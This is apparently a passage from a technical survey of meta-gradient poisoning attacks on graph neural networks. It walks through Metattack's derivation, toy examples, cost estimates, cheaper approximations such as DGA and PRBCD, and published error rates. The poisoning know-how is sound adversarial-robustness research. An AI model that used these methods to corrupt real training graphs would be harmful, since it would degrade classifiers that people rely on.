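*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) defines meta-gradients for any kind of training by treating training as a function from a vector of settings to a measurement of the trained model. In a graph attack, the settings are the entries of the adjacency matrix and the measurement is $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$.

Gradient descent starts from random weights $\theta_0$ and repeats

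$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A)$$

for $T$ steps, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The final weights $\theta_T$ stand in for the exact minimiser $\theta^*$. Zügner and Günnemann take 100 steps and add momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Unrolling means writing these steps out as one long formula. Each step is differentiable, so the whole formula is too.

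Now pick one pair of nodes and let $a$ be its entry in the adjacency matrix, treated for the moment as a real number. The chain rule splits the derivative of the final loss in two:

$$\frac{d\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{da} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial a}}_{\text{direct term}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \theta}\cdot\frac{d\theta_T}{da}}_{\text{term through the weights}}$$

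The direct term measures how the loss changes when the edge alters the model's input but the weights stay fixed, which is the gradient an evasion attack would use. The other term measures how the loss changes when the edge alters the weights but the input stays fixed. For small changes, the direct term corresponds to the entry in the weight-swap table for clean weights on the poisoned graph, and the other term corresponds to the entry for poisoned weights on the clean graph.

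Only $d\theta_T/da$ is hard to get. Differentiating the update rule gives it one step at a time:

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{da} = \frac{d\theta_t}{da} - \alpha\left(m_t + H_t\,\frac{d\theta_t}{da}\right), \qquad \frac{d\theta_0}{da} = 0$$

The recursion starts at zero because the initial weights are random and do not depend on the graph. It contains two kinds of second derivative, since each training step already uses a first derivative:

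- $m_t = \partial^2 \mathcal L_{\text{train}} / \partial\theta\,\partial a$ is the change in the slope of the training loss when the edge changes and the weights do not.
- $H_t = \partial^2 \mathcal L_{\text{train}} / \partial\theta^2$, the Hessian, is the change in the slope when the weights change and the edge does not.

At the first training step, changing the edge slightly changes the gradient of the training loss, so the weights move to a slightly different place. At the second step, the gradient differs both because the edge has changed and because the weights start from a different place. This continues to step $T$. Zügner and Günnemann write the whole bracket as a single total derivative of this gradient with respect to the graph, and a reader who mistakes it for a partial derivative will omit the Hessian term.

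Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, derived the same recursion for any iterative learning algorithm. Momentum fits in if the velocities join the weights in $\theta$. For plain gradient descent, the recursion adds up to

$$\frac{d\theta_T}{da} = -\alpha \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(I - \alpha H_{T-1}\big)\cdots\big(I - \alpha H_{t+1}\big)\, m_t$$

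Each training step contributes its own $m_t$ once, and every later step multiplies that contribution by a factor $I - \alpha H$. Where the loss curves upward and the learning rate is small, these factors shrink the contribution, so the edge's effect on early steps gradually fades as training continues.

If the weights have stopped changing, the recursion has too, and setting successive values of $d\theta/da$ equal gives $H\,d\theta/da = -m$. The implicit function theorem gives the same equation for an exact minimum, without unrolling. *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2019) gives conditions under which the recursion converges to this solution.

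Convergence also affects the choice between Meta-Train and Meta-Self. At a minimum of the training loss, $\partial \mathcal L_{\text{train}}/\partial\theta$ is zero. For Meta-Train, this gradient is the first factor of the term through the weights, so that term vanishes and only the direct term remains. The longer the surrogate trains, the less Meta-Train gains from differentiating through training. Meta-Self does not have this problem, because a minimum of the loss on the labelled nodes is generally not a minimum of the loss on the others.

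### Running the recursion backwards

The attacker needs only the product of the vector $\partial \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}/\partial\theta$ with the derivatives $d\theta_T/da$ for all pairs of nodes, and can compute it by working backward from the last training step to the first. This avoids computing $d\theta_T/da$ separately for every pair. On Cora-ML, Metattack's surrogate has 2,879 × 7 = 20,153 weights and there are 3.9 million pairs, so the full table of derivatives would hold about 80 billion numbers.

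Let $v_t$ be the derivative of the final loss with respect to the weights at step $t$. The calculation starts with $v_T = \partial \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}/\partial\theta$ and with a running total $g$ for each pair, set to the direct term. For $t = T-1$ down to $0$ it then repeats

$$g \leftarrow g - \alpha\, v_{t+1}\cdot m_t, \qquad v_t = (I - \alpha H_t)\, v_{t+1}$$

When the backward sweep reaches the start of training, $g$ is the meta-gradient for that pair. The vectors $v_t$ are the same for every pair, so one sweep produces all 3.9 million derivatives.

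The sweep computes the product $H_t v$ without building the Hessian, which would be a 20,153 by 20,153 matrix. The product is the gradient of a single number, $v \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{train}}$, with $v$ held constant. Standard automatic differentiation software can compute this gradient with a small multiple of the computation needed for an ordinary training step.

Franceschi and colleagues compare this backward order with the forward one. The forward order can discard old weights as it goes, but its running time grows with the number of hyperparameters. The backward order avoids this growth but must keep the weights from every training step in memory. With millions of candidate edges, only the backward order is practical, and its memory use is the main obstacle on larger graphs.

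### One edge and one training step

A small example shows what the term through the weights adds. A labelled node has feature 1 and target 1. It has no neighbours, but the attacker could link it to a node with feature −1. A test node with feature 1 is connected to neither. The model sums the features of a node and its neighbours and multiplies the sum by a single weight $w$.

Let $a$ be the possible edge, 0 if absent and 1 if present. The labelled node's sum is $1 - a$, so its training loss, half the squared error, is

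$$\tfrac12\big(w(1-a) - 1\big)^2$$

The slope with respect to $w$ is $\big(w(1-a)-1\big)(1-a)$, which at the starting weight $w=0$ equals $-(1-a)$. One step with learning rate 0.5 gives

$$w = 0.5\,(1-a)$$

The test node's output is $w \times 1$. Without the edge the output is 0.5, and with it the output is 0.

The derivative of the test output with respect to the edge is −0.5 if it includes the effect on $w$. The recursion gives the same value, since $m_0 = 1$ and therefore $dw/da = 0 - 0.5 \cdot 1 = -0.5$. With the weight held fixed, the derivative is 0, because the edge is far from the test node and does not enter its sum. An evasion gradient is therefore zero for this edge, even though changing the edge before training reduces the test node's output to zero.

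Suppose the test node's true value is also 1, so its loss is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$. The meta-gradient of that loss is $(w-1)\cdot dw/da = (-0.5)(-0.5) = 0.25$. This is positive, so an attacker who maximises the loss adds the edge.

### The surrogate

Metattack differentiates through the training of the linear surrogate that Zügner and colleagues designed for Nettack. They wanted a model that was easy to analyse and still averaged over neighbours. Without the nonlinear function between the layers, a GCN's two weight matrices sit side by side and merge into one:

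$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A\,(\hat A X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat A^2 X W\big)$$

Nettack also drops the softmax when it scores edges. Metattack keeps it, since it needs the class probabilities for the loss.

With the graph fixed, $P = \hat A^2 X$ is a fixed table of averaged features, and training $W$ is ordinary logistic regression on that table. The slope that each training step follows is

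$$\nabla_W \mathcal L_{\text{train}} = P_L^{\top}\,(Z_L - Y_L)$$

where the subscript $L$ keeps only the labelled nodes and $Y_L$ has a 1 in each node's true class. In words, each step adds a labelled paper's averaged features to the weights for its true class, and takes some away from the weights for the other classes.

Training spreads the effect of a bad edge to other nodes. Suppose an attacker links a labelled paper on neural networks to a paper on learning theory. The theory paper's vocabulary enters the labelled paper's row of $P$, and training strengthens the connection between those words and the class "neural networks". Any theory paper that uses the same words then gets a higher score for the wrong class, however far it is from the added edge.

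The simplicity of logistic regression also makes its meta-gradients better behaved. Engstrom and colleagues found that meta-gradients through standard neural-network training are often infinite and generally unhelpful for optimisation. They trace this to how abruptly the outcome of training can change when the settings change slightly. The logistic regression loss is convex in $W$, so under plain gradient descent with a small enough learning rate the factors $I - \alpha H_t$ never amplify a change. The drawback is that the attacker finds edges that damage a linear model, and these may not damage the victim's model.

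### From a gradient to a changed edge

An adjacency matrix holds only zeros and ones, but a derivative needs values in between, so Metattack treats the entries as real numbers while it differentiates. Every pair of nodes then has a derivative, including pairs with no edge, whose entry is 0. In 2018, Dai and colleagues similarly gave every pair of nodes a real-valued coefficient, but they applied this method to a trained model whose weights stayed fixed.

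The obvious next move, a small gradient step on the matrix, would put a tiny fraction in nearly every entry, and no paper cites another 0.003 times. Metattack uses the gradient only to rank the possible changes and then makes one whole change. The score of a pair $(u,v)$ is

$$S(u,v) = g_{uv}\,(1 - 2a_{uv})$$

where $g_{uv}$ is the meta-gradient. For a missing edge the bracket is +1 and the score is the gradient itself. For an existing edge the bracket is −1. Deleting the edge moves the entry down from 1 to 0, so the loss should rise if the gradient is negative. The largest score wins, not the largest absolute gradient, because an existing edge with a strongly positive gradient would be worth strengthening and the attacker cannot make it more than 1. Each change alters two entries of the symmetric matrix, and their derivatives count together.

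The full attack with the Meta-Self loss runs as follows.

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph with the known labels, and use it to predict a pseudo-label for every unlabelled node.
2. Draw new random weights and train the surrogate on the current graph for 100 steps, again with the known labels only.
3. Compute the loss on the pseudo-labelled nodes and its meta-gradient for all pairs of nodes.
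4. Flip the sign for existing edges, strike out the pairs that the constraints forbid, and add or delete the edge with the highest remaining score.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget is spent.

On Cora-ML with a 5% budget, steps 2 to 4 run 399 times, ranking 3.9 million node pairs each time. In total, the attack runs 39,900 training steps and backpropagates through each one. The pseudo-labels stay fixed throughout, and Peng and Xu argue that they become less useful as the graph becomes less like the one used to produce them.

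Retraining from random weights in each round adds noise to the ranking of edges. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, retrained a surrogate 500 times on the same graph and recorded the gradients of two edges. One edge's gradient averaged about 0.007 and the other's about 0.004, and attacking the first edge did more harm. But the two distributions overlapped, so a single training run could rank the weaker edge first. Metattack relies on a single run each time it picks an edge.

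### Why a derivative can misjudge a whole edge

The meta-gradient describes the effect of moving an entry slightly away from 0 or 1, but the attacker changes it fully from one value to the other. In the hand-worked example, the derivative of the test loss was 0.25, but the full change raises the loss by 0.375, from 0.125 to 0.5.

Longer training makes the mismatch much worse, as the table shows for the same example with more steps. When the edge is fully present, the labelled node's features cancel to zero, so the gradient with respect to $w$ is zero and $w$ stays at 0.

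| Training steps | Test output without the edge | Test output with the edge | True change | Derivative at $a=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0 | −0.875 | +0.125 |
| Until convergence | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

By the third step, the derivative has the wrong sign for the whole edge. Adding a small fraction $a$ of the edge shrinks the labelled node's sum from 1 to $1-a$. Given enough steps, training compensates with a larger weight, up to $1/(1-a)$, which raises the test output. The derivative is correct for this small change, but adding the whole edge makes the sum zero, and no weight can compensate for that. After three steps, an attacker who relied on the gradient would skip an edge that raises the test loss from 0.008 to 0.5.

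Using more training steps inside the attack does not always make it stronger. When Zügner and Günnemann cut the number of steps from 100 to 10 with a 5% budget, Meta-Self became weaker on Citeseer, where the GCN's error fell from 34.6% to 29.9%, and on PolBlogs, where it fell from 22.5% to 17.4%. But the attack became stronger on Cora-ML, where the error rose from 24.5% to 29.7%.

Calculus gives a limit on how wrong the derivative can be. Let $f(a)$ be the loss after training, and suppose its derivative changes at a rate of at most $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Then

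$$\big|\,f(1) - f(0) - f'(0)\,\big| \le \frac{\beta}{2}$$

The sign is guaranteed to be correct only if $|f'(0)| > \beta/2$. When $\beta$ is large, someone tuning a learning rate can take smaller steps, but an attacker who flips edges cannot, because each flip is a step of length 1.

Real graphs show the same problem. Liu and colleagues plotted the gradient for four edges as their values moved between 0 and 1. It changed smoothly but considerably. For three of the edges the value that earlier attacks used was higher than the average over the whole interval, and for the fourth it was lower. The average is the figure that counts, because

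$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(a)\,da$$

Their plots hold the trained weights fixed while the edge changes, so they leave out the kind of compensation in the table.

An attacker could avoid the approximation by making each candidate change and measuring the loss. Nettack does this with fixed weights, using a formula from Zügner and colleagues that updates each entry of $\hat A^2$ in constant time after an edge changes. With retraining, each exact score needs its own training run, so choosing 399 changes on Cora-ML would take about 1.6 billion runs.

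### Why the best edge at each step need not give the best set

Metattack greedily picks the edge that looks best at each step, without considering which edges it will add later. Because edges interact, this would not solve the bilevel problem even if the scores for single edges were perfect.

The one-weight model is enough to show the drawback. Suppose the attacker has a budget of two edges and the labelled node has four possible neighbours, two with feature −1 and two with feature 2.5. Training still takes a single step at rate 0.5, so the weight is half the labelled node's sum.

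| Edges added | Labelled node's sum | Weight | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| One neighbour with −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One neighbour with 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 0.281 |
| Two neighbours with −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 1.125 |
| One of each | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.031 |
| Two neighbours with 2.5 | 6 | 3 | 2.0 |

A greedy attacker first links a neighbour with feature −1, because that raises the loss to 0.5, while linking one with feature 2.5 gives only 0.281. The best second edge is then the other −1, for a final loss of 1.125. Linking both 2.5 neighbours would give a loss of 2.0, the highest of any pair, by making the weight far too large, but the greedy attacker misses this pair because its first edge does less damage. The gradient is a worse guide, because it wrongly predicts that the first 2.5 edge will lower the loss. A GCN averages neighbours' features instead of adding them, which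 limits this kind of overshoot, but its edges still interact through shared neighbours, node degrees and the learned weights.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues looked for such interactions in a trained two-layer GCN on Cora-ML. They sampled pairs of possible changes that share a node and compared the effect of each change alone with the effect of both together. For every node, they found several cases in which the two changes together had the opposite effect to each change alone, and several in which the gradient had the wrong sign for a single change. The weights were fixed throughout, so these effects did not come from retraining.

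A greedy attack therefore gives a lower bound on the damage possible within a budget. Another set of edges of the same size may reduce accuracy more. Meta-PGD can revise its early choices, so it is less likely to miss a better set, but it does not guarantee the best one either. In evasion tests, EvA's direct search reduced accuracy by about 11 percentage points more on average than the best earlier attack, a gradient method that already changes many edges at once.

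## Making the computation affordable

The exact meta-gradient attack takes a few minutes on a graph of 2,500 papers but would take years on one of 170,000. The attacker scores every pair of nodes, so time and memory grow with the square of the number of nodes. Researchers have found several ways to reduce the computation, but all of them leave out something that affects which edges the attack selects.

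### What the exact attack costs

Let $N$ be the number of nodes, $T$ the number of training steps the attacker differentiates through, and $|\theta|$ the number of weights in the surrogate. According to Zügner and Günnemann, choosing one edge change takes $O(T \cdot N^2)$ time and $O(N^2 + T \cdot |\theta|)$ memory, ignoring constant factors. The $N^2$ appears because each pair of nodes has its own derivative, which the backward sweep updates once per training step. The $T \cdot |\theta|$ term comes from storing the weights at each step.

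On Cora-ML, a 5% budget of 399 changes requires differentiating through 39,900 training steps. PubMed allows 2,216 changes and has 49 times as many node pairs, so the whole attack takes about 270 times as much computation.

Memory is a harder limit than time, because a program that runs out of it stops. With 32-bit numbers, one table with an entry for every pair takes up the following space. (ogbn-arxiv is a citation graph from the Open Graph Benchmark, a public collection of large test graphs.)

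| Graph | Nodes | One $N \times N$ table |
|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 32 MB |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 1.6 GB |
| ogbn-arxiv | about 169,000 | 115 GB |

The weight history is small by comparison. It takes about 8 MB on Cora-ML and less than 1 MB on PubMed, where the linear surrogate has only 1,500 weights.

In practice, programs use far more memory than one table takes up. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, ran Meta-Self with a 5% budget on a 24 GB graphics card. On Citeseer it used 17.6 GB, about a thousand times the size of one table, probably because automatic differentiation keeps several tables of intermediate results for every training step. But Meta-Self used slightly more memory on PolBlogs, whose table is a third the size of Citeseer's, so memory use must depend on more than the number of nodes.

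Zügner and Günnemann estimated that an ordinary graphics card could run Metattack on a graph of about 20,000 nodes. This is the usual figure, but it looks optimistic. Their own experiment at that size used an approximation, and in the 2023 tests the exact attack needed 22 GB of memory for a version of Cora with only 2,485 nodes.

That run made 253 changes in 172 seconds. If time grows as the formula predicts, the same card would take about a day on PubMed and almost six years on ogbn-arxiv, assuming it had enough memory.

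Attacking a defended model directly can take even more computing resources, since the attacker has to unroll the defence's own training instead of the linear surrogate's. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked seven defences, including GRAND, which trains on several randomly altered copies of the data at each step. To save memory, they used one copy per step during the attack and worked out part of the gradient by hand.

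### Treating the weights as constants

The substitute that requires the least computation is the first-order gradient, the baseline compared with Meta-Self earlier. It drops the term through the weights and keeps only the direct term, so it needs no second derivatives. The attacker needs no weight history and computes one derivative per pair instead of one per pair at every training step.

The attack also loses nearly all of its strength when it uses the first-order gradient. On Cora-ML, even a 10% budget raised a GCN's error only from 16.6% to 17.6%.

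Even DICE, a random attack, did more damage. It deletes random edges between nodes of the same class and adds random edges between nodes of different classes. It reached 18.0% at the 5% budget, but it uses the true label of every node, which a real attacker would not have.

### Adding up gradients during training

Zügner and Günnemann's second approximation takes a gradient at every training step and adds the results:

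$$g \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\lambda\,\nabla_A \mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\tilde\theta_t, A) + (1-\lambda)\,\nabla_A \mathcal L_{\text{self}}(\tilde\theta_t, A)\Big]$$

The tilde means the attacker treats the weights at step $t$ as constants, unaffected by the graph or by earlier steps. The number $\lambda$ balances the loss on labelled nodes against the loss on pseudo-labelled ones. The method is called A-Meta-Train when $\lambda = 1$, A-Meta-Self when $\lambda = 0$, and A-Meta-Both when $\lambda = 0.5$.

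Zügner and Günnemann adapted the sum from a 2018 shortcut for finding initial weights that suit many tasks. The sum does not follow from the exact formula. It is meant to favour edges that would have raised the average loss over all of training, instead of only the loss at the end.

The one-weight model used earlier shows why this can work. In that model, linking a labelled node to one with the opposite feature harms a test node elsewhere in the graph. If the weight is fixed at $w$, the derivative of the training loss with respect to the missing edge is $w(1-w)$. This derivative stays positive as training moves $w$ through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 towards 1, so the sum of these derivatives keeps growing.

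| Training steps | True rise in test loss | Exact gradient of test loss | A-Meta-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.469 | 0.063 | 0.438 |
| 3 | 0.492 | −0.016 | 0.547 |
| Until convergence | 0.5 | 0 | 0.667 |

A-Meta-Train's score favors the edge however long training lasts, but the exact gradient counts against it from the third step. A-Meta-Self always gives the edge a score of zero because it holds the weight fixed. The edge does not touch the test node, so it can affect that node's loss only by changing the weight.

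Results on real graphs are less tidy. These are a GCN's error rates after changes to 5% of the edges.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| First-order | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| DICE (random, uses all labels) | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| A-Meta-Train | 21.8% | 31.9% | 11.9% |
| A-Meta-Both | 20.7% | 28.6% | 19.8% |
| Exact Meta-Train | 22.0% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
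| Exact Meta-Self | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |

On the two citation graphs, A-Meta-Train did about as much damage as exact Meta-Train. This fits the earlier point that Meta-Train gains little from differentiating through a long training run. Exact Meta-Self did more damage than every approximation on all three graphs, and its lead grew with the budget. On Cora-ML, it was 2.7 percentage points ahead of A-Meta-Train with a 5% budget and 6.4 points ahead with a 10% budget.

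The choice of $\lambda$ is harder to settle. A-Meta-Train was better on Citeseer, and A-Meta-Both was much better on PolBlogs. For Cora-ML, Zügner and Günnemann report results for both variants in two tables. A-Meta-Both has an error of 22.5% in one and 20.7% in the other, while A-Meta-Train has 21.2% and 21.8%, so which variant has the higher error depends on the table. The difference between the two values for A-Meta-Both is larger than the stated confidence intervals allow. A difference of a percentage point or two between these variants is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

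The summed gradients save memory because the attacker can discard each step's weights after using them. In theory they don't save time, since every step still needs a derivative for every pair of nodes. In the 2023 tests, they used 45% to 67% of the exact attack's memory but took two to four times as long, possibly because the program makes a separate backward pass at each training step instead of a single pass at the end.

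The memory saving made an attack on PubMed possible in 2019. Zügner and Günnemann used A-Meta-Self with 30 training steps and changed 5% of the edges, or 2,216 in total. The GCN's error rose from 13.8% to 16.4%, compared with 15.3% under DICE. This small effect is little evidence of how robust a GCN is on PubMed, because A-Meta-Self was also weak on Citeseer, where the error after the attack was 28.6%, almost the same as on the clean graph.

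### Training for fewer steps

Cutting $T$ from 100 to 10 reduces the number of training steps that must be differentiated through on Cora-ML from 39,900 to 3,990. The gradient is still exact, but it is computed for a model that has barely begun to train.

The shorter run made Meta-Self stronger against a GCN on Cora-ML but weaker on the other two graphs. Zügner and Günnemann also tested two other victim models, column networks (another type of GNN) and DeepWalk, which learns from random walks on the graph and ignores node features.

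| Victim | Cora-ML, 100 → 10 steps | Citeseer, 100 → 10 steps | PolBlogs, 100 → 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 24.5% → 29.7% | 34.6% → 29.9% | 22.5% → 17.4% |
| Column network | 20.3% → 20.1% | 32.2% → 32.7% | 17.9% → 14.6% |
| DeepWalk | 28.1% → 31.5% | 34.6% → 45.6% | 59.0% → 16.8% |

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from these numbers. Zügner and Günnemann warn that ten steps can significantly hurt the attack, while Mujkanovic and colleagues cite the same appendix as evidence that Metattack needs very few steps. Which view the results support depends on the graph. On PolBlogs, every victim did better against the ten-step version. On Cora-ML, the ten-step version was at least as strong against every victim except the column network, where the difference was negligible. An attacker with enough time can run both versions and keep the more damaging graph.

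The one-weight model suggests why less training can help. After three steps, the derivative of the weight with respect to the edge is +0.125, which has the wrong sign. The first step contributes −0.125, the second 0, and the third +0.25. The first contribution reflects the damage the edge does, while the third reflects compensation that is possible only for a fraction of an edge, so the first is more useful. It is unknown whether this explains the Cora-ML result.

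Another way to shorten the calculation is to train for all 100 steps but run the backward sweep through only the last few. The weights are then fully trained, but the attacker ignores how the graph affected the earlier steps. This is reasonable when early effects fade quickly. In the one-weight model it would be a mistake, because it keeps the misleading last step and discards the first.

### Changing every edge at once

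Metattack starts a new training run for every edge it changes, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of changes. Liu, Wang and colleagues avoid this with Differentiable Graph Attack (DGA), which adjusts all node pairs together and picks which edges to change at the end.

1. Train the surrogate once on the clean graph, and give every pair of nodes a score for how likely it is to have an edge in the attacked graph. The scores start close to the clean graph.
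2. Draw a sparse graph from the scores by adding random noise and keeping the $k$ highest-scoring partners of each node.
3. Take one training step on that graph, starting from the clean weights.
4. Compute the gradient of the attacker's loss and adjust all the scores. Repeat from step 2.
5. Compare the final probabilities with the clean graph, and draw a set of changes that fits the budget, favouring pairs whose probability moved most. Do this several times and keep the set with the best attack loss.

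DGA approximates all of retraining with a single training step. It therefore ignores most of the training through which the graph affects the final weights but, unlike Metattack, it can revise its early choices of which edges to change.

The gradient in step 4 is the exact recursion cut to one step. It consists of the direct term minus $\alpha\, v \cdot m$, where $v$ is the derivative of the attacker's loss with respect to the weights and $m$ is the mixed second derivative of the training loss. One version of DGA drops the second part. The other estimates it by nudging the weights a small distance $\delta$ in both directions:

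$$v \cdot m \approx \frac{\nabla_A \mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta + \delta v) - \nabla_A \mathcal L_{\text{train}}(\theta - \delta v)}{2\delta}$$

This needs two ordinary gradients and no second derivatives. Surprisingly, the version that drops the term did more damage in seven of nine comparisons. This agrees with the later finding that edges from PGD, which also adjusts all pairs together, transfer well to poisoning. But the first-order gradient failed in 2019, perhaps partly because that attack chose edges one at a time.

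The table shows the computing resources each attack uses at a 5% budget and a GCN's accuracy after retraining. The DGA rows are for the version without the second term.

| Graph and clean accuracy | Attack | Time | Memory | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, 71.8% | Meta-Self | 114 s | 17.6 GB | 66.9% |
| | A-Meta-Self | 368 s | 7.9 GB | 70.0% |
| | DGA | 14 s | 1.3 GB | 66.9% |
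| Cora, 83.6% | Meta-Self | 172 s | 22.0 GB | 75.5% |
| | A-Meta-Self | 692 s | 13.4 GB | 81.7% |
| | DGA | 15 s | 1.6 GB | 78.1% |
| PolBlogs, 95.0% | Meta-Self | 225 s | 18.5 GB | 76.4% |
| | A-Meta-Self | 462 s | 12.3 GB | 92.2% |
| | DGA | 13 s | 1.1 GB | 87.0% |

DGA was 8 to 17 times faster than Meta-Self and used 13 to 17 times less memory. Liu, Wang and colleagues' description of the two attacks' performance as nearly equivalent is fair for Citeseer, overstated for Cora and wrong for PolBlogs. On PolBlogs, DGA lowered the GCN's accuracy by 8 points, while Meta-Self lowered it by almost 19. DICE, which picks edges at random, did as well as DGA there, with accuracy at 86.9% under both. DGA is stronger than Meta-Self when the budget is very small. With 1% of edges changed, it reduced accuracy on Cora to 79.9%, compared with 82.1% for Meta-Self.

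DGA's memory use still grows with the square of the number of nodes, because it keeps a score for every pair. On ogbn-arxiv, the scores alone would take up 115 GB. *Everything Perturbed All at Once* tests DGA on graphs of at most 2,485 nodes and leaves an extension to large graphs for future work.

### Considering fewer edges

An attacker has to stop scoring every pair of nodes to get rid of the $N^2$. Zügner and Günnemann suggested filtering out unpromising pairs in advance, since only a small fraction are worth considering, but they did not build such a filter.

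On Cora-ML, 71% of the changes Meta-Self made were new edges between papers on different topics. An attacker could therefore consider only pairs whose predicted topics differ, but this filter is weak because, with seven topics, it keeps most of the pairs.

Working on part of the graph saves much more. In an experiment on attackers with limited knowledge, Zügner and Günnemann ran Metattack on a subgraph with 30% of the nodes, and so about 9% of the node pairs, then copied the changes into the full graph. With a 10% budget, this raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 21.2%, while attacking the whole graph raised it to 34.5%. On Citeseer, the subgraph attack barely changed the error (28.5% to 28.7%).

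Random sampling has worked better. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) introduced PRBCD, the version of PGD that works on one random block of pairs at a time. After each gradient step, PRBCD scales the probabilities so that the expected number of changes fits the budget. It then keeps the promising pairs and replaces the others with new random ones. At the end, it draws several sets of changes and returns the most damaging one. A greedy variant, GRBCD, makes the changes with the largest gradients in each block until it has used up the budget.

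Memory now depends on the size of the block. Mujkanovic and colleagues used blocks of a million pairs on ogbn-arxiv, and the probabilities for one block take about 4 MB. Over 200 rounds the attack could sample at most 200 million pairs, or 1.4% of the 14 billion in the graph. This can be enough because an attacker needs a good set of edges, and a large graph has many such sets.

PRBCD began as an evasion attack, but the same sampling works with meta-gradients. *Poisoning × Evasion* (Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann, 2023) combines PRBCD with Meta-PGD's approach, so the attacker differentiates through training only for the pairs in the current block. The number of rounds also no longer depends on the budget. Its block-size tests used 125 rounds, while Metattack would need 2,216 for a 5% budget on PubMed.

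On PubMed, this attack reduced a GCN's accuracy from 78% to 12%, well below the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. An evasion attack with the same budget left accuracy at 41%.

Better optimisation is only one of several possible reasons why this result differs so strikingly from the 2019 result on PubMed. Erdogan and colleagues trained the GCN on 60 labelled papers, while Zügner and Günnemann used almost 2,000, or 10% of the graph. Erdogan and colleagues see the shortage of labels as the main reason poisoning did so much damage. Their attacker also knew the victim's architecture and did not have to preserve the degree distribution. They also counted every PubMed link twice, so if they took 5% of that figure, the attacker could make twice as many changes.

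The required block size is an open question. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* found that block size matters more on larger graphs, and that extra rounds can make up for a small block. Erdogan and colleagues found that very small blocks weaken the attack, but that returns diminish once the blocks cover much of the matrix. Akhondzadeh and colleagues increased PRBCD's block size from 500 to 4 million and saw no noticeable improvement. The required size seems to vary with the graph, so the practical check is to double the block and see whether accuracy falls further.

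### Scores without gradients

Some attacks, such as the global attack DICE, don't use gradients. For attacks on single nodes, Ngo and colleagues propose L1D-RND, which chooses the node at the other end of an edge by its degree and features. They describe its results as surprisingly strong for a method that needs so little computation. With one change per target on Cora, it made a retrained GCN misclassify 15% of the targets, about half the rate of the gradient-based attacks.

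EvA's genetic search needs very little memory because it stores each candidate attack as a list of changed edges. On large graphs, it divides the attacked nodes into groups and attacks the groups in turn, each with its share of the budget. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that dividing the nodes improved the attack on ogbn-arxiv by at least 8% and also helped PRBCD. However, the search is practical only while the weights stay fixed.

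A formula would be cheaper than any search. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, derived one for changes to node features. In a linear GCN with $L$ layers, changing the features by $\Delta X$ changes the output by

$$\hat A^L\, \Delta X\, W$$

where $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix. The output is linear in $\Delta X$, so if the features can take any value and the total size of the change is limited, the best attack has an exact solution. It changes each node in proportion to the square root of its number of neighbours plus one, and it moves all nodes along the same direction in feature space, which depends only on the weights. The graph and the model contribute separate factors, which is the separation in the title.

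Their attack, SepAttack, uses a version of this formula for single target nodes. The table gives the time per target and the share of targets misclassified after five feature changes.

| Attack | Cora, time | Cora, success | Citeseer, time | Citeseer, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepAttack | 5 ms | 23.0% | 12 ms | 19.5% |
| Nettack | 352 ms | 19.5% | 417 ms | 10.5% |
| IG-Attack | 154 s | 13.0% | 524 s | 6.0% |

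IG-Attack averages gradients over several points between the old and new values of a feature. Mafi and colleagues did not time Metattack, and these figures don't indicate how fast a poisoning attack on edges could be. The formula also does not apply to edge changes. Changing an edge changes $\hat A$, which the model applies once per layer, so the output is no longer linear in the attack. The formula also treats the weights as fixed, so it leaves out retraining. Mafi and colleagues list edge changes as an open problem.

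### Graphs with more than 100,000 nodes

No meta-gradient attack on a graph of this size was found in work from 2025 and 2026. PubMed, with 19,717 nodes, is the largest graph in both the 2019 and 2023 experiments that compute or approximate gradients through training.

Tests on ogbn-arxiv use attacks other than Metattack. *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026) describes Metattack as computationally infeasible there and tests its defence with PRBCD instead. Ngo and colleagues found that even PGD, which does not differentiate through training, runs out of memory on ogbn-arxiv because it needs the full adjacency matrix. Mujkanovic and colleagues poisoned the graph, but only with edges transferred from an evasion attack.

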